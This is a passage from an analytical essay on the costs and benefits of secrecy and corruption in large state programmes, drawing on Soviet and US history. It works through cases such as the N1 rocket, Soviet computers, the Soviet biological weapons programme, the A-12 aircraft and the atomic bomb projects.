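The timing gives him some support. Fomin says the Soviet government published most freely in the 1920s and early 1930s. He dates the change to 1932, after Japan had occupied Manchuria, on the Soviet border. Soviet military spending rose from 2.3% of GDP in 1930 to 8.2% in 1932. The official statistical yearbook had 690 pages in 1935, and its 1939 counterpart had 207. Britain and Germany also withheld their economic statistics from the public during the war.

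Diplomacy explains the government's secrecy about its defence budget better than either regime security or fear of attack. The government published honest figures until 1929 and began falsifying them in 1930, when it wanted to join disarmament talks in Geneva. It went back to honest figures in 1936, after hopes for disarmament had collapsed and war was closer. If the threat of war were the whole explanation, secrecy should have grown as war became more likely.

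The party had also adopted its first rules on secret documents by 1922. In 1927, well before Japan invaded Manchuria, it spelled out the need-to-know principle, and the government began using numbers in place of names to hide arms factories. The censors also concealed the famine of 1933, though news of it would have been far more useful to the leadership's critics at home than to a foreign military.

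Fomin (2026), in *The history of secrecy in the context of wars*, repeats the argument but accepts that the censors of the 1930s were guarding against internal threats, which he regards as part of preparing for war. Harrison thinks the distinction between internal threats and war matters little, because communist leaders saw the country's survival and their own as the same thing.

The evidence suggests that the danger of war explains much of the tightening of secrecy in the 1930s, but not the origin of the rules or everything they hid. Fomin's criticism doesn't undermine Harrison's four costs, since tracking secret documents takes the same work whatever the reason for the secrecy. But it does affect where else those costs are likely to appear, because if a foreign threat is enough to produce heavy secrecy, democracies will sometimes incur them too.

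### Secrecy in the United States

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent, tell anyone about the invention without permission, or appeal. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, and lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

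Secrecy orders were easier to impose than to remove. Reviewers from four government agencies looked at the applications, and any one agency could have an invention declared secret, but all four had to agree to release it early. An official at the time described a tendency to "play it safe" and leave the orders in place.

Gross used the mass release to measure the effects of secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). An invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, so he could compare long and short periods of secrecy. He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year to allow for differences between technologies. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents stayed secret for much longer.

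Firms that had a large share of their wartime patent applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed much of the government's wartime research. Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because if it were, large firms would have reacted more than small ones.

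Secrecy also held back other inventors. Among patents from firms and inventors without those government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after comparison with similar patents that were never secret. The difference was clearest in inventions that followed three or four years later, then faded. So people seem to have built on the hidden ideas late rather than forgotten them.

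Gross found no such effect for the agency's contractors, possibly because they could ask for permission to share a secret invention with approved people, especially military suppliers. A state project's staff would be more like these contractors than like outside firms, so the project could avoid much of the damage Gross measured if it let information move between its own teams.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions from the public. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books only once the orders ended in 1945. In the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical maker, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, compared with about 10% of those from patents that officials had not reviewed for secrecy. These findings don't show whether foreign spies learned about the inventions.

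The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force of nine senior American scientists to study secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, which included Edward Teller, one of the main figures behind the hydrogen bomb. They guessed that closely guarded information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year when the information is vital. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had learned about American wartime nuclear work very quickly, and that secrecy had not delayed British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long.

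The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of scientific and technical information it kept secret by perhaps 90%. It wanted most research to be open. Secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and for things like war plans and the weaknesses of weapons already in service. With fewer secrets, officials could guard the remaining ones more carefully.

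It was especially critical of "special access" rules, which resemble compartmentalisation in restricting information to a small list of people. It judged them "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs", because too few good minds would work on the problem. But it made an exception for conditions like those of the Second World War, when most of the best scientists were working full-time on secret military research, so even a restricted project could have a suitable range of people. Secrecy does much more harm to a project when most of the people who could help are outside it.

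The task force had no measurements to support these expert judgments. It argued, for example, that American microwave electronics and computing pulled ahead after the government released its wartime research in 1946, but both fields might have grown quickly anyway. It also reported that secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people, but secrecy was probably only part of the reason, since by 1970 the Vietnam War had turned many academics against military work. Still, the group had long experience of defence research, and it included people with no obvious reason to weaken American security.

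### When secrecy pays

Secrecy has three main benefits for a state project. It can stop a rival from stealing the work, let leaders make decisions quickly, and preserve surprise.

Quick decisions are the least certain benefit of secrecy. A leader who decides in private does not have to persuade voters, courts or lobbyists, which can save months at the start of a project. But in the labour-camp case, officials spent years avoiding a decision because they feared the secrecy law.

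Surprise is a clearer benefit of secrecy, since an enemy who does not know about a weapon cannot prepare a defence against it. But secrecy can also harm the side that keeps it. Harrison, in *Secrecy and the Soviet State*, blames secrecy for the way Russia invaded Ukraine, with soldiers who believed they were on a training exercise and a president who expected victory within three days.

Harrison also argues that the Soviet leadership must have valued secrecy highly, since it accepted such large drawbacks to keep it. This seems right, but much of the benefit went to the leaders themselves, whom secrecy protected from scrutiny. A government may therefore choose far more secrecy than is good for its projects.

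Protection from theft is the benefit of secrecy that is easiest to compare with the delay it causes. Suppose a programme would take 24 months if everyone could talk freely, and a rival who stole the work would save six months. Compartmentalisation that prevents the theft is worthwhile if it lengthens the programme by less than 25%, or six months. At 20%, it adds 4.8 months, which is less than the rival would have gained. At 30%, it adds 7.2 months, and the project would have kept a bigger lead by working openly and letting the rival steal the work.

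This assumes that the theft would certainly happen without secrecy and certainly would not happen with it. If secrecy only halves the chance of theft, from 100% to 50%, its expected benefit falls to three months and the break-even point falls to 12.5%:

| Extra time from compartmentalisation | Months lost | Net effect on the lead if secrecy always prevents the theft | Net effect if it halves the chance of theft |
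|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.6 months gained | 0.6 months gained |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.2 months gained | 1.8 months lost |
| 30% | 7.2 | 1.2 months lost | 4.2 months lost |

The percentages are only illustrations. Neither Harrison nor Gross measured how much compartmentalisation slows a single project. The calculation also treats a month lost by the project as equal to a month gained by the rival, which makes sense in a close race. If there is no rival nearby, or if the rival has nothing to gain from the stolen work, the delay has no offsetting benefit.

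The task force's advice to reserve secrecy for the last stages looks good in this example. If the project works openly for 18 months and imposes compartmentalisation for the final six, a 30% slowdown delays it by 1.8 months instead of 7.2. Secrecy is then worth the delay even if it only halves the chance of theft. This holds only if most of what is worth stealing comes from those final months. If the early research alone would save the rival six months, the secrecy starts too late to protect it.

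## Large state programmes that failed or fell behind

Nobody has measured how much corruption or secrecy sets back a whole programme, so the best evidence comes from the histories of particular projects. The Soviet N1 Moon rocket, the Soviet Union's national family of computers, its biological weapons programme and the US Navy's A-12 stealth aircraft all disappointed the governments that paid for them. Because these cases are all disappointments, they can show how corruption and secrecy do damage but not how often. For each project, it helps to ask whether it would have worked with the same money, technology and rivals if everyone had been honest and free to talk.

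### The N1 Moon rocket

The N1 was the Soviet counterpart to the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. In June 1960 the Soviet government approved a rocket weighing 1,000 to 2,000 tons that could put 60 to 80 tons into orbit. The government gave the work to the design bureau of Sergei Korolev, whose earlier rocket had launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The 1962 design had 24 engines in its first stage, and the version that flew had 30. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and each time it failed before the second stage could take over. The government suspended the programme in 1974. Soviet citizens first read about it in 1989, when the newspaper Izvestiia published an article that the censors had repeatedly rejected.

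Once Soviet engineers and journalists could write about the N1, they often blamed its failure on a quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko wanted toxic propellants that ignite on contact and can stay in a missile's tanks for long periods. He refused to build the engines Korolev wanted, and the two men stopped speaking. The job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

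Siddiqi (*Fighting Each Other*, 2014) tested that story using Korolev's and Glushko's letters and the arguments they put to an official review. In July 1962 a commission of dozens of scientists, engineers and military officers spent two weeks on the N1 plans. Korolev's engineers calculated that their propellants would lift more and that their engines would need an initial investment of 8.1 million rubles, against 18.9 million for Glushko's. Glushko objected that large liquid-oxygen engines tended to burn unevenly, and his own had exploded on the test stand in the early 1950s. Korolev answered that a newer, more efficient type of engine, which American engineers thought was beyond current technology, would avoid the problem. The commission unanimously sided with Korolev.

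Kuznetsov's engines then needed far more testing than they got. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the country's main test site, and there was little money for new test stands, which came late. Only a test firing of the whole first stage would have shown how the engines behaved together, but the project's leaders decided not to build a stand that could hold it, so all 30 engines ran together for the first time in flight. If each of 30 engines works 99% of the time, all of them will work on only about 74% of launches. The N1 could lose a few engines and keep flying, but an engine that blew up could wreck its neighbours.

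The engines' later history partly supports each side. Kuznetsov's team kept working after the cancellation and eventually certified its engine for flight. In 2013 an American company flew two of the stored engines on its Antares rocket. The basic design could work, although another of the stored engines failed in October 2014 and destroyed an Antares seconds after launch. The engines Glushko had offered for the N1 also worked, and they still power the Russian Proton rocket. If Korolev had accepted them, he would have had an experienced engine builder with access to test stands. The quarrel therefore did real harm, even though Korolev probably had the better technical argument. When Glushko took over Korolev's old organisation in 1974, he himself immediately proposed giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen.

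The popular story doesn't explain how Glushko could refuse to work on the most expensive space project in Soviet history. Siddiqi traces this to the military, which paid for almost the whole space programme and depended on Glushko for missile engines. The military wanted missiles that crews could launch at very short notice and had little use for a Moon rocket. Rodion Malinovskii, the defence minister, told air force officials in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. His successor, Andrei Grechko, refused a request for help, saying "I won't give you money". Korolev tried to win the military's support with proposals such as a belt of hundreds of military satellites, and admitted in a letter that some of his proposals might seem fantastic.

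Favouritism and inflated promises made things worse. The officials who approved space projects understood missiles but knew little about judging spacecraft. Designers exaggerated what their machines could do, gave optimistic timetables and warned that the Americans were ahead. Korolev and Glushko both cited American rockets as proof that they were right about the propellants. Designers also had patrons in the party, whom officials were afraid to offend. In the late 1960s the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could not choose between two rival missile designers, so he paid for both and wasted billions of rubles. The government also funded work on a competing Moon rocket with Glushko's engines while more than 500 organisations were building the N1. In 1966 it tried to restrain the designers by requiring them to circulate a detailed technical plan before they approached the country's leaders.

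Secrecy explains much less of the N1's failure. It hid the programme from the public. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, published under a pseudonym because his name was a state secret for most of his career, according to the introduction to his memoirs, *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011). But dozens of outside experts had examined the N1 plans in 1962, and Glushko wrote to the government to condemn Kuznetsov's engine after a failed ground test, so the people who could have paid for better testing had heard that something was wrong. Chertok warns that all memoirs are subjective, and he worked for one side of the quarrel.

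If the N1 programme had been honest and open, it would probably have had fewer competitors for its money, and its leaders might have argued less bitterly over engines. It would still have had a reluctant customer, a new kind of engine and too few test stands. The Soviet atomic bomb project had almost unlimited resources and, for years, no rival design bureaus, so it avoided the N1's shortages and infighting.

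### Soviet computers and the copying of IBM

The Soviet Union was a serious competitor in computing in the late 1950s, according to *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis on Western export controls and Soviet technology. Several institutes designed their own computers, but a program written for one often could not run on another, and factories struggled to make enough machines. Meanwhile, American companies were putting computers into ordinary businesses. Soviet planners wanted to do the same, partly because they hoped better accounting would reduce waste and graft.

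On 30 December 1967 the Communist Party and the Soviet government ordered the mass production of computers for the whole economy. The order allowed for foreign equipment and expertise. The planners modelled the computers on IBM's System/360, a family of machines of different sizes, announced in 1964, that could all run the same programs. IBM was not a partner in the Soviet project. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies built the resulting Unified System, usually known by its Russian initials, ES.

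Some of the country's leading specialists objected. Sergei Lebedev, one of the founders of Soviet computing, thought the country should develop its own designs. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister in the radio industry, had been negotiating with the West German company Siemens and the British company ICL, either of which could have given Soviet engineers a partner to learn from. He warned that the IBM design was already obsolete. He lost the argument, resigned in 1970 and later said the country had chosen the wrong path.

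Levin argues for the decision in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. He was deputy director of the new Moscow research centre that led the project, so he was defending his own work. He rejects the phrase "direct copying" and says that Soviet engineers reproduced only IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and connections that programs and attached devices rely on, and designed the underlying hardware themselves.

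This still required access to a real IBM machine. In 1970 the centre sent programmers to East Germany to experiment on one, and in 1971 it got its own second-hand System/360 running. Factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow made the first Soviet models, with planned speeds from 20,000 to 500,000 operations per second. The participating countries showed their machines at a Moscow exhibition in the summer of 1973.

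Copying gave the Soviet Union software that would have taken it years to write, when its own operating systems were still at an early stage. It also gave engineers international standards for magnetic tapes and disks, where earlier Soviet equipment had been clearly slower and had less capacity. Because the overall design already existed, teams could work on many problems at once. East Germany and Bulgaria could take on parts of the job because everyone was building to the same specification.

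Copying IBM kept Soviet computers permanently behind, because engineers could not reproduce a machine until IBM had finished it. By the 1973 exhibition, IBM had already brought out the System/360's successor. The government cut funding for independent designs, and some of the best researchers left the field. In the early 1970s Levin and his colleagues had to invent what he calls a "new philosophy" to explain why the ES machines were better than the BESM-6, a popular Soviet original. He admits that the new machines were unreliable and that the most powerful models came late. Systems with a significant number of screens, which let many people work on a computer directly, appeared only between 1985 and 1987, when personal computers were already making the ES machines obsolete.

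Cappiello treats secrecy as one reason Soviet computing was weak. Leonid Vladimirov, an engineer and journalist who defected in 1966, described specialists so afraid of revealing secrets that they kept quiet even about work that was not secret. Military researchers had more money than civilian ones but worked in greater isolation, and their advances did not spread easily. The US armed forces also paid for much computing research, but the American government encouraged civilian use of the results. In 1963 the American computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider urged his colleagues in a memo to make their systems compatible so that they could exchange data. Soviet researchers in different ministries would have found this kind of informal exchange much harder.

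This evidence shows that secrecy was a nuisance, but not how large its effect was. Vladimirov was one defector, and the Soviet Union differed from America in many other ways. Plenty of the fragmentation also had nothing to do with secrecy. When Sulim tried to merge Moscow's computer institutes into the new centre, their directors refused because they were busy with their own machines and customers and feared that their institutes would disappear into what Levin calls a "common pot". Levin blames many of the later faults on poor coordination among the organisations that designed, built and used the computers. The planners also intended the ES machines for both civilian and military use from the start, so civilian and military computing were not completely separate.

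The decision to copy had more to do with money and haste. In 1966 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told a party congress that buying foreign patent rights would save hundreds of millions of rubles on research. But Western export controls prevented the Soviet Union from buying all it needed. The United States and its allies restricted computer sales through a joint committee, and even when a sale was approved, the buyer could be limited in where it used the machine and required to report regularly on how it was used. Soviet planners expected their Eastern European allies to obtain technology that the Soviet Union could not buy directly.

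Without secrecy, Soviet computing would probably have been less divided, but it would still have faced export controls, cautious factory managers and a shortage of customers who could switch suppliers. Corruption barely appears as a cause in this history. The case also shows that a design is of little use without people who understand it. The economist David Dyker, quoted by Cappiello, argues that older industrial technology could be learned from manuals and finished products, while newer technology relied on close contact with people who already had the skill.

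### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Secrecy did more damage to the Soviet biological weapons programme, partly because the programme was illegal. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons but kept working on them, so it had to hide the programme's existence as well as its results.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that bioweapons programmes depend on organisation and management as much as on information and scientific expertise. Her 2014 book of the same title expands the argument, drawing on two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) set out her account in detail and criticise parts of it in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

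Her account rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together. People could write some of it down, but they discover they have it only when a colleague watches them work. For example, a technician may have adjusted a standard procedure years ago and never recorded the change. Other skills are too complex or unconscious to describe, and newcomers learn them only through long collaboration.

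The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved bioweapons work from one site or team to another. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, equipment and written recipes were not enough, because the skill lay in the accumulated experience of the people who worked there.

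In a secret programme, people who have a skill may never meet those who need it. Soviet central planning added to the problem by rewarding people for following the approved procedure, whether or not it worked. Political interference and shortages made honest experiments even harder, and some people faked their results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the Soviet structure "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently" and argues that hiding the programme made it much more expensive.

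The American programme had skilled staff and a full set of research, production and testing facilities, but after almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Both programmes fell short of their goals even though their faults were different, which suggests that the work itself was very difficult. Some of the Soviet shortfall would probably have occurred under any system.

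In Eden and colleagues' review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that the book never defines success. For many years the Soviet programme did not give its generals the battlefield weapons they wanted, but it built up enormous stocks. Hymans thinks an accidental release in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather. A programme can be a military disappointment and still be capable of mass killing. He makes a similar point about South Africa's programme, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a failure even though it succeeded in its main assigned task of supplying weapons for assassinations.

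Hymans also asks how such a badly organised Soviet programme accomplished anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and its division into many parts may have helped by making it harder for Moscow to interfere with every scientist, even though the divisions also kept scientists from sharing knowledge. Iraq's programme also started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but it was smaller, and Saddam Hussein's regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Hymans's idea fits the few known cases, but nobody has tested it properly.

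Secrecy was probably a major cause of the Soviet programme's slow progress. Its effect is hard to separate from that of central planning, because both kept people apart and the Soviet Union always had both. Once the treaty was in force, an open programme was impossible, so Soviet leaders had to choose between a slow, expensive secret programme and none at all.

### The A-12 stealth aircraft

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics the development contract, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and a first flight due in June 1990. It planned to buy hundreds of the planes. The A-12 was a special access programme from the start, the kind of restricted project that the Defense Science Board had warned about in 1970. By January 1991 no A-12 had flown. The aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight, eighteen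 months late and at least $1 billion over budget, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, refused to rescue it.

Much of the trouble came from ordinary engineering problems, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) describes. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had too little experience with the advanced composite materials that the plane needed to evade radar. They allowed nine months from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal, and their drawings, tools and parts all came late. The two companies were also competing against each other for an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst thought this made them reluctant to share technology.

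The contract gave the companies a strong financial reason to be optimistic rather than admit any of this. The price was fixed, so they had to absorb costs above the ceiling. They also relied on regular payments that the government had to reduce if either side forecast an overrun. Government auditors later calculated that the companies had been overpaid by about $227 million because they had not used an acceptable forecast of the final cost.

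The official inquiry, led by the Navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, reported in November 1990 that a long series of warnings had led to no action. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) accepted the inquiry's account of events within the Navy and the Pentagon and agreed with all its recommendations.

In March and July 1989 a Navy cost analyst told the A-12 programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that the contract might exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million. Elberfeld gave his superiors a lower estimate, though Beach also supported his claim that he had forcefully warned them of major challenges. That October the Pentagon's comptroller warned that the programme was two years late and $500 million over the ceiling, but the warning was shelved because nobody agreed with it. In December the Navy accepted a major design review before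 the companies had finished the work, according to GAO's *Events Surrounding the Navy's A-12 Aircraft Program* (1992), a chronology by Congress's auditors.

The clearest warning came from Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst who got access to the secret figures in late March 1990. Within a day he concluded that the A-12 was $1 billion over budget and a year behind schedule. His superior, John Betti, thought Christle was too new to the programme to be taken seriously. Cheney attended two briefings at which the figure came up, but other officials assured him that the programme was under control. On 26 April he told members of Congress that the A-12 was doing well.

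Eight days later the companies told Elberfeld they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's head of acquisition. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who ranked between them, did not want to present a problem without a solution, because the head of acquisition might then choose one that Calvert disliked. He told Elberfeld to reduce the briefing to a two-page paper. Someone cut the paper to one page, and then Calvert told Elberfeld not to bring it. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally told the Navy that they could not meet the schedule, the price or some of the specifications.

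Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy among the four main causes. Officials who worked for Cheney and the Navy secretary could not examine the programme, its managers abandoned standard reporting procedures, and people shared information orally instead of in writing. Christle's experience supports this, since someone with his skills and access might have found the overrun months earlier. But his warning made no difference, and the people who played down or ignored the bad news already had access. Beach concluded that existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly, and the Department of Defense Inspector General repeated that conclusion.

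Misreporting therefore explains more of the failure to act than secrecy does. The inquiry mainly found bad judgment and poor oversight, not bribery, though criminal investigators were still examining the companies' payment requests in early 1991. Honesty and openness would have let the Pentagon change or cancel the contract sooner, perhaps before it ordered six more aircraft, but they would not have made the plane lighter.

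The American system corrected itself once the truth came out. In the seven months after the companies' admission, Beach completed his inquiry, a congressional committee questioned the Navy secretary, and the government cancelled the contract. The Navy censured and reassigned two senior officers and asked another to retire early, and Betti resigned. Soviet citizens, by comparison, did not learn that the N1 programme had existed until about fifteen years after it ended.

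### The causes side by side

Favouritism and misreporting appear as important causes among the four cases, although they affected the projects in different ways. Stolen money does not appear as an important cause in any of them. The weights in this table are judgments.

| Programme | Corruption, including misreporting | Secrecy | Money and outside limits | Design and technical difficulty | Rivalry and management |
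|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N1 Moon rocket** | Moderate: patrons protected rival projects, and designers exaggerated | Small: insiders knew about the problems | Large: a reluctant military and too few test stands | Large: new engines and no firing of the complete first stage | Large: the leading engine designer refused to take part |
| **Soviet computers** | Little evidence | Moderate: it separated military from civilian research | Large: export controls and pressure to save on research | Moderate: a copied design was always behind the original | Large: institutes refused to merge and coordinated badly |
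| **Soviet biological weapons** | Moderate: some people faked results | Large: it kept people from passing on skills, but the illegal programme needed it | Moderate: shortages | Large: the American programme struggled too | Large: rigid planning and political interference |
| **A-12 aircraft** | Large for the delay in discovering the problems, small for the problems themselves | Moderate: few people could check the figures | Large: a fixed price that rewarded optimism | Large: unfamiliar materials and an unrealistic schedule | Moderate: the two partners were competitors elsewhere |

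## Secret state programmes that succeeded

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret, in under three years. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, despite a wrecked economy and far more fear and falsification. Soviet engineers also did respectable work on jets and rockets while the police were arresting some of the best of them. These cases show that secrecy and corruption do not always ruin complicated technical work. They cannot show how often secret projects succeed, because a selection of successes is biased in the opposite direction from a selection of failures.

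### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the American bomb programme in September 1942. He strictly limited what workers were told to what their own jobs required, and the sites were far apart. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. At its peak the project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

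Leslie Groves wanted to keep the Manhattan Project secret from Germany, the Soviet Union and the US Congress, which he feared would cut his budget or burden him with investigations. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), judges that he succeeded against Germany and Congress but failed against the Soviet Union. The success against Germany is weak evidence that the secrecy was effective, since the Germans had decided not to pursue a bomb seriously. Secrecy from Congress was more useful because it let Groves spend about $2 billion without defending it in public, though it would also have protected anyone stealing from the project.

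The physicist Richard Feynman later described how the secrecy rules created a danger at Oak Ridge. Workers there did not know what their uranium was for, so they stored it in ways that could have started a chain reaction and released deadly radiation. The army wanted to keep them ignorant. Feynman, sent by Los Alamos to help, told the managers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger, and the army gave way.

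The other case was at Los Alamos itself, where young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. In their first nine months they finished three problems. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. That is nine times as fast, but Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had lost interest in the work, so secrecy can't explain the whole difference.

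Oppenheimer, who ran the scientific side of Los Alamos, kept it fairly open internally. He held regular technical meetings where the scientific staff could discuss the whole bomb. Groves disliked this but accepted it, and in exchange the scientists lived on an isolated, guarded site where the army read their mail and restricted their travel.

The openness probably helped in 1944, when the laboratory found that its plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires one piece into another. The plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons and would have blown itself apart too early. The alternative was implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with carefully shaped explosives. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been arguing for it since the laboratory's introductory lectures in spring 1943. Within weeks of the discovery, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion.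 Theorists, chemists and explosives experts then had to solve the problem together. That would have been very hard if they could not discuss each other's work, though nobody can say how many months the openness saved.

The openness of Los Alamos also helped the spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American, separately gave Soviet intelligence the implosion design. Fuchs would have learned less in a more compartmentalised laboratory. But Soviet agents also got plant designs for Oak Ridge, where the rules were much stricter, and a machinist at Los Alamos supplied details of bomb parts. Fewer than one in a thousand employees spied, and together they handed over about 10,000 pages. Compartmentalisation limited what each spy could steal but did not keep spies out. Most spied out of political conviction, and the project needed talented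 physicists too much for Groves to turn away every one with left-wing sympathies.

Oppenheimer's compromise still looks right. A month's delay mattered a great deal to a country at war, and the Soviet project was then a small research effort that could not have used the information quickly.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists understood the basic science before the spies sent them anything. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. They relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. David Holloway, who wrote the standard book on the Soviet project, describes this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

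Soviet leaders were much slower to act. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, and did nothing with it for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, which explains some of the delay. But Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, also distrusted the intelligence, excellent as it was. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who said Beria thought the enemy was trying to lure the country into spending heavily on something useless. In early 1945 the Soviet project still had perhaps 1,000 people.

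The bombing of Hiroshima removed Soviet doubts about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later Stalin made building one the state's highest priority and told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Prisoners did much of the construction. Even so, the project missed its first target date of 1947 by two years. Uranium was scarce at first, and Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found hidden in a German town had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Technical problems later shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

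On 29 August 1949 the project tested a bomb that closely followed the American plutonium design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy the design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested ideas in seminars and let others work them out, which gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) says Beria deliberately let the scientists think their discoveries were new, because they cared so much about being first. Holloway says many of them assumed another secret Soviet group had already worked on the same problems. Hargittai describes the work as frustrating, since managers assigned tasks and left no room for people's own ideas. Harrison's account is hard to reconcile with the other two, and different groups may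 have believed different things.

Holloway estimates in his book that Soviet scientists could have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952 without stolen American secrets, according to Carnegie Quarterly. This estimate, an informed judgment rather than a calculation, implies that the secrets saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the secrets might have saved no time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that they removed a lot of uncertainty. Some saving seems likely, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, which fits Holloway's date, although by then its designers had learned from their earlier copy of the American bomb.

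Stolen information can also mislead, as it did in the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American design, which went to a Soviet team under Zeldovich. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on a separate team under Igor Tamm that did not receive it, came up with a different design that worked in 1953. The American idea was a dead end, but Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists kept trying to make it work until early 1954. The American physicist Hans Bethe had written in 1952 that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail as the Americans had.

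### How the physicists kept some autonomy

In 1948 the Soviet authorities imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theories on biology and banned genetics. Party philosophers wanted a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, which they considered ideologically suspect. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, said that Beria asked Kurchatov about purging the two theories, Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both, and Stalin called off the campaign. Golovin's account is second-hand, but the campaign did stop.

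Holloway concludes that "the bomb saved a small island of intellectual autonomy", as quoted in a review also titled *Stalin and the Bomb*. He goes further in a passage quoted by Peierls in The New York Review of Books, calling the physicists "the closest thing to civil society in the Stalinist regime". On this account, the bomb protected the independence that had helped produce it. Peierls adds that physics had already survived an ideological attack in the 1930s. He credits brave senior physicists and the absence among them of an ambitious fraud like Lysenko. The project therefore began with people who had kept their professional standards, which a dictator could not have created by order in 1945.

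The protection helped Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, hire on merit under a system that usually did not. One personnel report complained that he paid too much attention to people's qualifications and too little to their politics. Khariton was a Jewish scientist with a Cambridge doctorate and a mother in Jerusalem, and people often denounced him to the police. A police official told him not to worry, saying he believed none of the letters. When investigators went after Lev Altshuler, a physicist who had defended genetics in public, Khariton told Beria that he needed him, and Beria left Altshuler alone.

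All of this depended on Beria's permission. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on the bomb's governing committee, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. Kapitsa was off the project by mid-1946. In 1952, according to The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton, Beria sent two leading mathematicians to the laboratory, apparently as replacements if the hydrogen bomb failed. Peierls repeats a story that Beria had a list of scientists to arrest if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

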